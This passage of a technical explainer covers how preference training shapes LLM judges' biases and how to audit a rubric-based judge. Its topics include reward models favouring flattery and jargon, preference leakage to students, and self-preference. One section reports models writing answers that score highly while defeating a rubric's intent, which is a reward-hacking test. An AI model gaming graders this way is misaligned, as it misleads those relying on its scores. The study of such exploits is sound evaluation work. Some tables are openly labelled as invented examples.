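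Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, provide the theory for this comparison. RLHF looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its answer $y$ to a question $x$, without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best solution satisfies

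$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

So training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that the training implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one compares two of those answers. The difference in their implied rewards is then $\beta$ times the difference between their log ratios.

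Here is an example with two answers of 100 tokens each.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability before preference training | −110 | −150 |
| Log probability after | −120 | −140 |
| Log ratio (after minus before) | −10 | +10 |
| Perplexity after | 3.3 | 4.1 |

A has lower perplexity than B under the finished model. But preference training made A less likely and B more likely, and the implied reward is higher for B by $20\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that is 2 points of reward, and under the Bradley-Terry model of human choices, B would win about 88% of comparisons. A still has lower perplexity because preference training only reduced the large lead it had from pretraining and instruction tuning.

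The starting model has to be the checkpoint from just before preference training, usually the instruction-tuned model. A ratio against the base model would include the effect of instruction tuning. The formula is exact only if training fully solved the problem above. Real training only approximates the solution, so the ratio describes how training changed the model better than what the labelers wanted. If $\beta$ is unknown, the ratio still shows which answer training favored. Log ratios add up over tokens, so the two answers should be about the same length.

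Log ratios can also mislead when the text is very improbable. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared one-word answers and found that junk tokens that neither model would write could have huge log ratios. They fixed this by multiplying each log ratio by the word's average probability under the two models. This doesn't work for long answers, whose probabilities are all tiny, so a tester should use only answers that the model might plausibly have written.

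A log ratio can also depend too much on exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of scorer from the same six language models on the same preference data. One used the log ratio as its score, and the other computed a score from the model's internal representation of the answer. The log-ratio scorer did worse when the test answers were paraphrases or translations, although it did as well or better on mathematics and code. According to their analysis, training that raises the ratio of one answer can leave the ratio of a reworded version unchanged, or even lower it. Averaging the ratio over several wordings of each answer is therefore safer.

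Razin and colleagues reached the same main conclusions with scorers trained to output a verdict on whether an answer is good, which is close to what a prompted judge does. A model can therefore differ in what it has learned to write and what it has learned to approve of, even after training on the same data. The log ratio measures only what the model has learned to write, so its verdicts before and after training need to be compared separately.

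### Some preferences arrive with preference training, others long before

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gives an example of a preference that appears at this stage. The models continued a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the user types "heads" or "tails", so a neutral predictor should give both the same probability. Nguyen used 100 pairs of tasks and varied both their order and which side of the coin selected the harmful task.

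In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed flat through pretraining and instruction tuning, then jumped towards the harmless task after DPO. A parallel version, trained to reason at length, also went through DPO but never developed the bias. Its preference pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct version's pairs compared chat answers. So what the preference pairs reward seems to matter more than the use of DPO, though the two versions also differ in their earlier training data.

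This was a prediction task, not a grading task. But post-training normally adjusts a model only on the assistant's replies, and here the preference spread to predictions of what the user would type, so it could plausibly spread to grades too.

By contrast, nearly all of one small model's bias toward social stereotypes was there before preference training began. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 2 1B on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. A score of 0.5 means no preference for either. The model scored 0.591 after instruction tuning, 0.599 after DPO, and between 0.594 and 0.598 during the reinforcement learning that followed.

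In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data.

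Fine-tuning still changed belief bias (accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable) a lot in both original models, in opposite directions. On one measure, it went from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 and from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo. The study did not cover preference training, but the same swap would work with two sets of preference data.

### What reward models inherit and what preference data adds

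Most of the evidence on preference training concerns reward models, which usually score answers without a rubric and so have no instructions to follow or ignore. A prompted judge might have the same preferences but still score by the rubric when the two conflict. Studies of reward models can therefore show where a preference comes from, but not how far a prompt can override it.

Developers build reward models from existing language models, and Christian and colleagues found that the choice of language model affects the scores. They had ten leading reward models score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the answers by score. Words about individual achievement, such as "success", ranked higher in reward models built on Meta's Llama, and words about relationships, such as "love", ranked higher in those built on Google's Gemma.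 The word probabilities of two of the underlying language models differed in the same way, in both their pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early, stabilized about a third of the way through, and never closed. With other data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference, and even that did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two. So for these values, preference training mostly reduced a difference that already existed. A tester who saw only the finished Llama reward model might easily have mistakenly attributed its preference for "freedom" to the preference data.

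Preference data can still add biases of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models, all trained on the public Skywork preference data, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

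Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from Skywork. People had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one did. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that training turns small imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

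The sizes of the imbalances don't fit that explanation very well. List formatting had the larger imbalance, yet reward models agreed with people most closely on it, differing on only about 15% of pairs. The reward models' preference for jargon was far out of line with people's, even though the imbalance there was slight. The reward models may have amplified a weak signal in the data, or they may have inherited the preference from the language models they started from. No comparison with those starting models is available to settle this.

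An intervention gives better evidence that preference data matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had an unwanted feature, then trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 or 5 points for list formatting and flattery. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark stayed almost the same. Preference data can evidently weaken these preferences, which makes it more believable that earlier preference data strengthened them.

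The study also included three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Their training data is secret, so nobody outside the companies can check it for the same imbalances.

### When the judge's taste is in the graded model's training data

A judge's preferences can also enter the models it grades. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, and may then use that stronger model as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the advantage this gives the trained model *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a copy of a small pretrained model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the answers of these "students".

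The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If $w_{\text{own}}$ is the student's win rate with its teacher as judge and $w_{\text{other}}$ its win rate with the rival's teacher, the student's excess is

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

and the score is the average over the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

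With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score was 23.6% for GPT-4o against Gemini, 16.4% for Llama against Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o against Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the team also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
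|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

These scores show that judges disagree in a way that favors their own students, but they don't show which judge is right. Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style. When asked to identify their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing.

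The leakage score was 5.2% instead of 23.6% when the student wrote pairs of answers and learned through DPO from the teacher's choices between them. In this experiment, imitating a model's answers transferred far more of its preferences than learning from its choices did. If a judge favors a related model, the cause could therefore be the instruction data or the preference data.

A prompt meant to reduce the bias did not help. On human-labeled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, GPT-4's excess errors in the student's favor were 17.8 points without the prompt and 18.3 with it. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced them to 7.3.

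### Base models make poor judges

Few studies have compared checkpoints as prompted judges. The closest is *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Each judge compared its own answers with another model's, in both orders. The base models' prompts also included two examples of the task. The study measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of three stronger models gave them.

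On one set of comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B overrated itself by 25.6 points as a base model and by 0.2 points after post-training. A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad would produce much the same figures as the base model, so the drop does not establish that post-training removed a bias. Suppose a weak model's answers win only 10% of the time according to the panel. If that model judged at random, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time and seem to overrate itself by 40 points. The 41.7 points that Chen and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model they tested, may have arisen this way.

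Each version also judged its own answers, so the texts changed along with the judge. "Post-trained" covers both instruction tuning and preference training, so the effect of preference training alone is unknown. Llama's result also depended on its opponent. Against Qwen2.5-7B, with both models post-trained, it overrated itself by 6.1 points.

Post-training may also make a model better at grading. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers train leading models extensively as judges because they and their customers use the models that way. A change in scores between checkpoints can therefore come from improved grading skill, changed preferences, or both.

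### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether preference training alone makes a prompted judge harder to steer with a rubric. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct could be used for this test because it has public checkpoints from before and after DPO. Conflict items, where the rubric and the judge's trained preferences favor different texts, would separate the judge's ability to apply the rubric from its own preferences.

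A tester could run the earlier test of warm and blunt replies on each checkpoint, with the same texts and the same two opposite prompts, in both orders. Reading the verdict from the probabilities of the labels "A" and "B" works best, since a less trained model may not answer in the right format. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used first-token probabilities this way to compare base and instruction-tuned judges.

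These are invented results.

| Checkpoint | Right when told to pick the warmer reply | Right when told to pick the blunter reply |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 80% | 76% |
| After preference training | 96% | 74% |

Average accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, so the judge has improved, but the gap between the columns has grown from 4 points to 22. Log odds separate the two changes. Let $m_W$ be the log odds of choosing the warm reply when the prompt asks for warmth and $m_B$ the log odds of choosing it when the prompt asks for bluntness. Then

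$$\text{preference} = \frac{m_W + m_B}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of the rubric} = \frac{m_W - m_B}{2}$$

In the example, preference training increases the effect of the rubric from 1.3 to 2.1 and the preference for warmth from 0.1 to 1.1. The judge now follows the rubric more closely but is also more biased toward warmth, and the rubric still has the larger influence. The same calculation on any single checkpoint shows which influence is larger for that pair of rubrics.

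To link the verdicts to the training, the tester can use the log ratio to measure how far DPO shifted the model towards the warm reply in each pair, then check whether the judge fails to follow the "blunter" rubric most often where that shift was largest. The test replies should not come from Qwen3 32B, because Ettinger and colleagues used its answers as the preferred ones in many of Olmo 3's preference pairs. A general preference for Qwen's style could then be mistaken for a preference for warmth.

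Even this would show only that the change happened during DPO. To show that warmth in the preference data caused it, someone would have to repeat DPO from the same starting checkpoint with warm and blunt answers winning equally often, using several random seeds. If the preference for warmth still grew, the imbalance in the data could not explain it.

Outside testers can't make this comparison for GPT, Claude or Gemini because their developers don't release the intermediate checkpoints. Results from an open model are weak evidence about a closed one, since even two versions of Olmo had different preferences after DPO. A tester can still establish that a closed judge's preference comes from its weights and measure how far the prompt overcomes it, but can't attribute the preference to RLHF.

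## Audit one judge from start to finish and decide what to change

Most people who use a judge cannot see its earlier checkpoints or retrain it. They can still measure how much its verdicts depend on their rubric and how much on its training preferences, then choose a remedy. The order of the tests matters because an unsettled item or a position effect can look like a training preference.

Suppose a bank uses a judge to compare replies to customer complaints. Its rubric says that the more formal reply should win, but the bank suspects that the judge prefers chatty replies. The bank could audit the judge as follows.

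1. Fix the judge's version, settings and output format, and remove every pair whose winner the rubric leaves open.
2. Run the unchanged prompt several times, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
3. Collect 200 pairs of replies that give the same information at about the same length, one formal and one chatty. Write two rubrics, one under which the more formal reply wins and one under which the chattier reply wins.
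4. Have the judge compare each pair under both rubrics and in both orders, which makes 800 verdicts per run.
5. Compute a prompt-free score for every reply. Whichever reply it favors, one of the two rubrics favors the same reply (an aligned item) and the other opposes it (a conflict item), so each pair supplies one of each.
6. Estimate how much the criterion, the prompt-free score and the order each affect the verdicts.

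A single failure may be noise, so it is worth rerunning the case before reading much into it. Roy and colleagues repeatedly sampled their judge's verdicts on cases where it had disagreed with people, using the same rubric, and about 60% of the failures came out right. A failure that disappears on a rerun is probably a close call, while one that recurs in every run and in both orders is better evidence of a preference.

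The best prompt-free score is the log ratio of a reply's probabilities before and after preference training. If the judge is closed, the bank could instead ask it which reply is better without naming a criterion. This isn't strictly prompt-free, because the judge may apply a reasonable standard for what "better" means for a bank.

### A model of the verdicts

Logistic regression is the usual way to estimate how several influences affect a choice between two options. Call the two replies X and Y. The model is

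$$\ln\frac{P(\text{X wins})}{P(\text{Y wins})} = w_c\,c + w_t\,t + w_p\,s$$

where $c$ is +1 if the criterion favors X and −1 if it favors Y, $t$ is +1 or −1 depending on which reply the prompt-free score favors, and $s$ is +1 if X comes first and −1 if it comes second. The regression finds the weights $w_c$, $w_t$ and $w_p$ that fit the verdicts best. If the right-hand side adds up to $L$, the probability that X wins is $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

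Suppose the bank's audit gives a weight of 1.2 for the criterion, 0.8 for the training preference and 0 for position.

| Items | Log odds of following the rubric | Share that follow the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | 88% |
| Conflict | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | 60% |

If 80% of the items in the bank's ordinary test set are aligned, the judge agrees with the rubric on 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 60% of them, or about 82%. GPT-4 became popular as a judge because it agreed with people at a similar rate. The bank couldn't tell from this figure alone that its judge picks the wrong reply in two out of five conflict items.

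The criterion is still the stronger influence here, because in this model it outweighs the training preference whenever the judge follows the rubric on more than half of the conflict items. The aligned items are also needed to tell a preference from plain inaccuracy. For example, a judge with a weight of 0.4 on the criterion and 0 on the preference would follow the rubric on 60% of both kinds of item.

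These averages can hide position effects. With a position weight of 0.6, the judge would follow the rubric on 87% of aligned items and 59% of conflict items, almost the same as before. But on the conflict items, it would choose the right reply 73% of the time when that reply came first and 45% when it came second. Someone who tested only one order could conclude that the judge usually follows the rubric on conflict items or that it usually doesn't, depending on the order they used.

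With only two influences, the tester can calculate the weights by hand, as with the warm and blunt replies. The criterion's weight is half the sum of the two log odds (2.0 and 0.4), and the preference's weight is half their difference. Regression is useful when the tester wants to add position or length, or to use the size of the prompt-free score as well as its direction.

### How many items it takes

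If the judge follows the rubric on 60% of 200 conflict items, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The whole interval is only just above 50%, so the result is barely enough to conclude that the rubric outweighs the preference. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of items, so halving its width takes four times as many, or 800. An interval of plus or minus 5 points takes about 370 items, and plus or minus 3 points takes about 1,025.

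These counts refer to pairs of replies, not verdicts. The 800 verdicts in the bank's audit come from only 200 pairs, and the judge will often treat a pair the same way in both orders and in every rerun. Resampling whole pairs, with all their verdicts, gives a confidence interval that accounts for this repetition.

With 200 items of each kind, the interval for the criterion's weight would run from roughly 0.9 to 1.5, and the interval for the preference's weight from roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Although these intervals overlap, the evidence still favors the criterion as the stronger influence, because the difference between the weights equals the log odds on the conflict items, whose interval excludes zero.

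### Auditing the rubric as well

Roy and colleagues' *PReMISE* is the most developed audit of judges that use written rubrics, but it addresses a different question. It checks whether a rubric is well formed, whether its scores are repeatable, whether it helps predict people's choices, and how easily an answer can score highly while violating the rubric's intent. It also uses logistic regression with the judge's score differences on each criterion as inputs, but to predict people's choices rather than the judge's. Across nine rubric sets, the regression predicted 61% to 70% of human choices on pairs it had not been fitted to.

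No rubric set did best on every measure. The judge's verdicts were steadiest with Auto-Rubric's criteria in the prompt. At least one of five runs departed from the majority on 13.9% of pairs, compared with up to 37.8% for the other sets. But on average only 3% of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a given prompt, which is less than one criterion out of 20. The judge may have been steady because it rarely had any criteria to apply.

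The last of the four checks is worth adding to the bank's audit if the scores will be used as a training reward. Roy and colleagues had one model write answers designed to score well under a criterion while defeating its purpose, and a second model confirm which ones did. At first, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. After the criteria were revised, for example to cap the score of answers with a certain flaw, 36.0% did. The second model was fallible, since human raters agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits it reported.

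### What the result covers

The bank's audit would show how one judge applies one rubric to one kind of text. A different rubric may be easier to follow or may conflict with a stronger preference. With other texts, the prompt-free scores may differ so little that the preference hardly matters.

Changing the judge can change the outcome of training even when the rubric stays the same. *Judging the Judges*, an October 2026 study (unrelated to the two other papers with that title), trained copies of a small Qwen model with rewards from five judges that all used one rubric. The copies' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on the judge.

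*SoK* (2026), a survey of how to grade law exams, proposes a small experiment for finding where such differences come from. Two judges grade the same sample of answers several times under each version of the rubric. The tester then compares the variation due to runs, rubrics and judges with the variation between answers. *SoK* warns that scores can vary little and still be wrong, because a poor rubric can produce the same error on every answer.

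The weight for the training preference depends on how well the prompt-free score captures that preference. Suppose the score points to the wrong reply in one pair out of five. Some conflict items would then be classed as aligned, and some aligned items as conflict, so the bank's results would be 82% and 66% instead of 88% and 60%. The estimated preference would fall from 0.8 to about 0.45, although the judge had not changed. A small weight can therefore mean that the preference is weak or that the score captures it poorly.

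The weight on the prompt-free score can also be too large. If chatty replies are also easier to understand, the weight may include the effect of clarity, which is available to the judge in the text. A preference measured by the score also need not come from RLHF. Spangher and colleagues ran base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on the same prompts and chose not to attribute the differences to post-training.

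### From the pattern to a remedy

| Pattern in the audit | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric allows either answer to win | Missing trade-off | State which criterion takes priority |
| Verdicts change when nothing in the prompt does | Noise in close comparisons | Take the majority of several runs, or allow ties |
| Verdicts follow the order of the answers or the direction of the scale | Position or number habit | Combine both orders or both directions |
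| Errors are about as common on aligned items as on conflict items | The judge cannot detect the quality | Use a stronger judge, or add scored examples or a reference answer |
| Errors are much more common on conflict items | Training preference | Make the instruction firmer, let the judge reason, or use a judge trained to apply stated principles |
| The judge rejects answers that match a surprising reference answer | Conflicting knowledge | Say that the reference decides, even if it seems wrong |
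| A verdict on one criterion changes when others join the prompt | Interference between criteria | Ask about one criterion at a time |
| The judge passes more of its own failures than other models' | Self-preference or shared blind spots | Use a panel without the graded model |
| The judge follows the rubric but disagrees with experts | The rubric omits what the experts know | Add the experts' knowledge to the rubric |

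The remedy for judges whose knowledge conflicts with the reference is the least developed. Firmer instructions only partly worked on GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges to treat the reference as authoritative, but they did not test this.

Some preferences are easier to correct outside the judge. In the October *Judging the Judges* study, training with several of the judges made the model's answers much longer. One version's answers averaged 2,930 characters and another's 1,058, yet their rewards were almost equal (0.296 and 0.295). A length penalty during training kept answers short without reducing the reward. A program can apply such a penalty whatever the judge prefers, as long as it can measure the trait being penalized.

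After any change, the bank should repeat the audit on new pairs, because the revised prompt may suit only the first 200.

### Judges trained to follow stated principles

A training preference comes from a judge's weights, so further training is a natural remedy. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of this in *RewardAnything*. They wrote 200 principles for judging answers, such as avoiding jargon or giving relevant examples. They used 150 to train Qwen3-8B as a judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ranking answers by the principle in the prompt. They put the other 50 in a benchmark, RABench.

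The training raised accuracy on RABench from 71.3% to 81.9%, on principles the judge had never seen. When the team left the principles out of both training and testing, accuracy was 67.4%, so the judge was using them. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, where the model learns to imitate finished verdicts, instead lowered accuracy to 62.3%.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 82.5% without any special training, so prompting a stronger model worked about as well. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it was one of the four models whose consensus set the correct rankings (two people then checked each ranking). But RewardAnything also learned from rankings produced this way.

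RABench probably contains few conflict items. FsfairX, a reward model not trained to follow stated principles, scored 71.4%, about the same as Qwen3-8B, so a general sense of which answer is better seems to be enough to judge many of the pairs correctly.

A second benchmark in the study, RM-Bench, is closer to the bank's audit because it compares correct answers with incorrect ones. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer is more detailed and polished, and in the hard ones, the incorrect answer is. Yu and colleagues gave every model a principle that put accuracy ahead of style and length. For a model that gives polished answers higher scores, the easy comparisons are therefore aligned items and the hard ones are conflict items. The last two columns show the logistic model applied to their results.

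| Model | Easy | Hard | Weight for correctness | Weight for polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 74.4% | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 89.4% | 84.4% | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 69.5% | 1.31 | 0.48 |
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 89.3% | 52.6% | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 87.1% | 35.3% | 0.65 | 1.26 |

These weights are rough because each percentage averages over mathematics, code, chat and safety, but they distinguish models that perform similarly on the easy comparisons. The Mistral reward model gets 87% of those right, but its preference for polish is about twice as strong as its response to correctness. GPT-4.1 also has a noticeable preference for polish.

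RewardAnything did best on the hard comparisons, and training increased its weight for correctness. The improvement didn't come from removing a preference for polish, because Qwen3-8B hardly had one before training and the weight for polish then rose slightly. Much of the improvement was in mathematics and code, so the judge may have become better at finding errors as well as at following the principle. These results don't show that the same training would remove a strong preference from another judge.

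Other methods reward judges for something other than following the rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches people's choice. The judge therefore earns no reward for following a rubric that favors the answer people rejected. *CDRRM* (2026) trains its judge to justify each verdict from the rubric before choosing, which makes verdicts easier to check, but its training pairs also come with a preferred answer.

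*RightDiff* (2026) uses stricter prompts to produce its training data. They require a separate comparison on each criterion and forbid any consideration that no criterion covers. But they have the model weigh the criteria instead of counting them, so the model still supplies the weights when criteria disagree. The judge trained on its verdicts may learn those weights.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that all the judges it tested lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training. Feng and colleagues found that most of the six fine-tuned judges they examined gave more consistent verdicts than before fine-tuning. One of them, JudgeLRM, became less consistent, which they blame on biases in its training data.

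Before adopting a trained judge, the bank could test it on PrincipleBench, from *RLBFF* (2025). The benchmark has 487 items in which one answer satisfies a stated principle and the other doesn't, and a judge gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the answers in both orders. PrincipleBench does not reverse the principles, so it can't replace the bank's own conflict items.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric

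A judge can score all the criteria in one prompt or each in a separate prompt. A single prompt takes less compute, but the criteria can affect one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference". In one of its examples, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when scoring only that criterion, and 2 out of 5 when the prompt also included comprehension and readability.

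Four tests from the study fit easily into an audit. The tester can compare the judge's verdict on a criterion alone with its verdict on the same criterion in the full list, compare a short list with a longer one, shuffle the list, or add irrelevant criteria from another conversation. Rerun noise was small, with every model repeating its verdicts at least 98% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the average difference between separate and joint scores on science answers, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

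In the study's HealthBench results, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of individual criteria, but on every criterion for only 36% of conversations. The 36% figure sounds worse than it is because, with ten criteria per conversation, independent changes at the rate seen for individual criteria would leave only 30% of conversations with no changed verdicts.

Putting all the criteria in one prompt worsens small judges' verdicts most. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two methods in eight settings, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the standard. The single prompt lowered accuracy in seven of them. It made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to pass an answer on any criterion, especially those early or in the middle of the list, but changed the verdicts of GPT-OSS-20B much less. Huynh and colleagues found that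 GPT-4o also tended to answer "yes" when it received a whole checklist at once.

But separate verdicts are not always better. In the interference study, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 72.9% of criteria when it judged them separately and 77.3% when it judged them together. Qwen3-32B did better with separate verdicts, agreeing on 83.0% of criteria compared with 81.5% together. Related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context. In the same study, training judges to reach the same verdict either way raised Qwen3-8B's agreement between the two methods from 77.4% to 91.4% on science answers, but on HealthBench the trained Qwen3-8B agreed less with GPT-4.1 than before.

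Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three language-model judges both ways on nine sets of texts and reached the same main conclusions each way.

People also let their judgment of one criterion influence another, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of twelve essay judges, at first seemed to find a stronger halo effect in judges than in people. On the same essays and scale, however, no judge had a stronger effect than the worse of the two human raters. The measure depended heavily on the statistical setup, and the study leaves open whether judges or people have the stronger effect. If human raters have a halo effect, a judge without one may agree with them less.

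Splitting the answer is riskier than splitting the rubric. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), judges broke an answer into single claims and checked each against a reference. Where completeness mattered, this did worse than one overall judgment for every judge tested, presumably because checking the claims that are present doesn't reveal what is missing. On one dataset, splitting the reference and looking for each part in the answer was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than an overall judgment. But on a small set with looser labels, checking the answer's claims did slightly better than an overall judgment.

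For the bank, separate prompts are a sensible default when the judge is small or when shuffling the criteria changes many verdicts. They multiply the number of requests, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises far less than the number of requests.

### Rubrics with expert knowledge

A judge can follow a rubric faithfully and still miss what an expert would notice. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a pitch for a company that would tutor schoolchildren in China for profit. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 and praised its tone and formatting. Neither mentioned that China had banned such businesses in 2021.

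Song and colleagues' remedy, MERG, has the judge write down what an expert would know about the task and which superficial features might mislead a judge. The judge then writes its own rubric and scores the text. With MERG, Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

MERG reduced the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement came from shared attention to surface features. They also report that agreement rose by 0.22 for educational writing and 0.27 for academic writing, and fell by 0.06 for literature. These figures are hard to reconcile with the overall drop, because no domain they report fell by nearly as much.

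Their best-known figure is that shared rubric structure accounts for 62% of the agreement between judges. They compared judges that wrote their own rubrics from scratch with judges that wrote their own criteria under five fixed headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity). The average correlation between judges was about 0.24 without the shared headings and 0.62 with them. The difference, 0.38, is roughly 62% of 0.62.

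The experiment shows that agreement between judges partly reflects the rubric they share, so that agreement is weak evidence that they understand quality. It doesn't show that 62% of their agreement is false, because judges with different rubrics are answering different questions. Two good examiners would also disagree more if one graded style and the other graded evidence. The 62% figure also depends on the starting point. If the comparison began from the correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 that Song and colleagues report elsewhere for MERG, the share would be about 23%.

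The study had no expert scores, so it can't show that MERG's verdicts were more accurate. A judge that writes its own rubric may also write its preferences into it. Feng and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when they wrote a rubric first, with 16.1% fewer reversals when the answers swapped places. But *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and that more computation did not close the gap. The law-exam survey also says that an expert must review any rubric a model drafts.

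Even a rubric from experts can leave out something important, because it lists only the criteria they thought of in advance. *JudgmentBench* (2026) created answers with known differences in quality and found that direct comparisons identified those differences much better than rubric scores did, in less than half the time. The study suggests using a rubric to inform a comparison instead of adding up its scores.

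If the bank wants to add expert knowledge, it could ask its complaints staff to explain their choices on 50 pairs and turn the recurring reasons into criteria. It should then compare the old and new rubrics on pairs that other staff have judged without seeing either rubric. The new criteria also need their own conflict items, because a judge that applies "more formal" well may still ignore "admits the bank's mistake in the first sentence".
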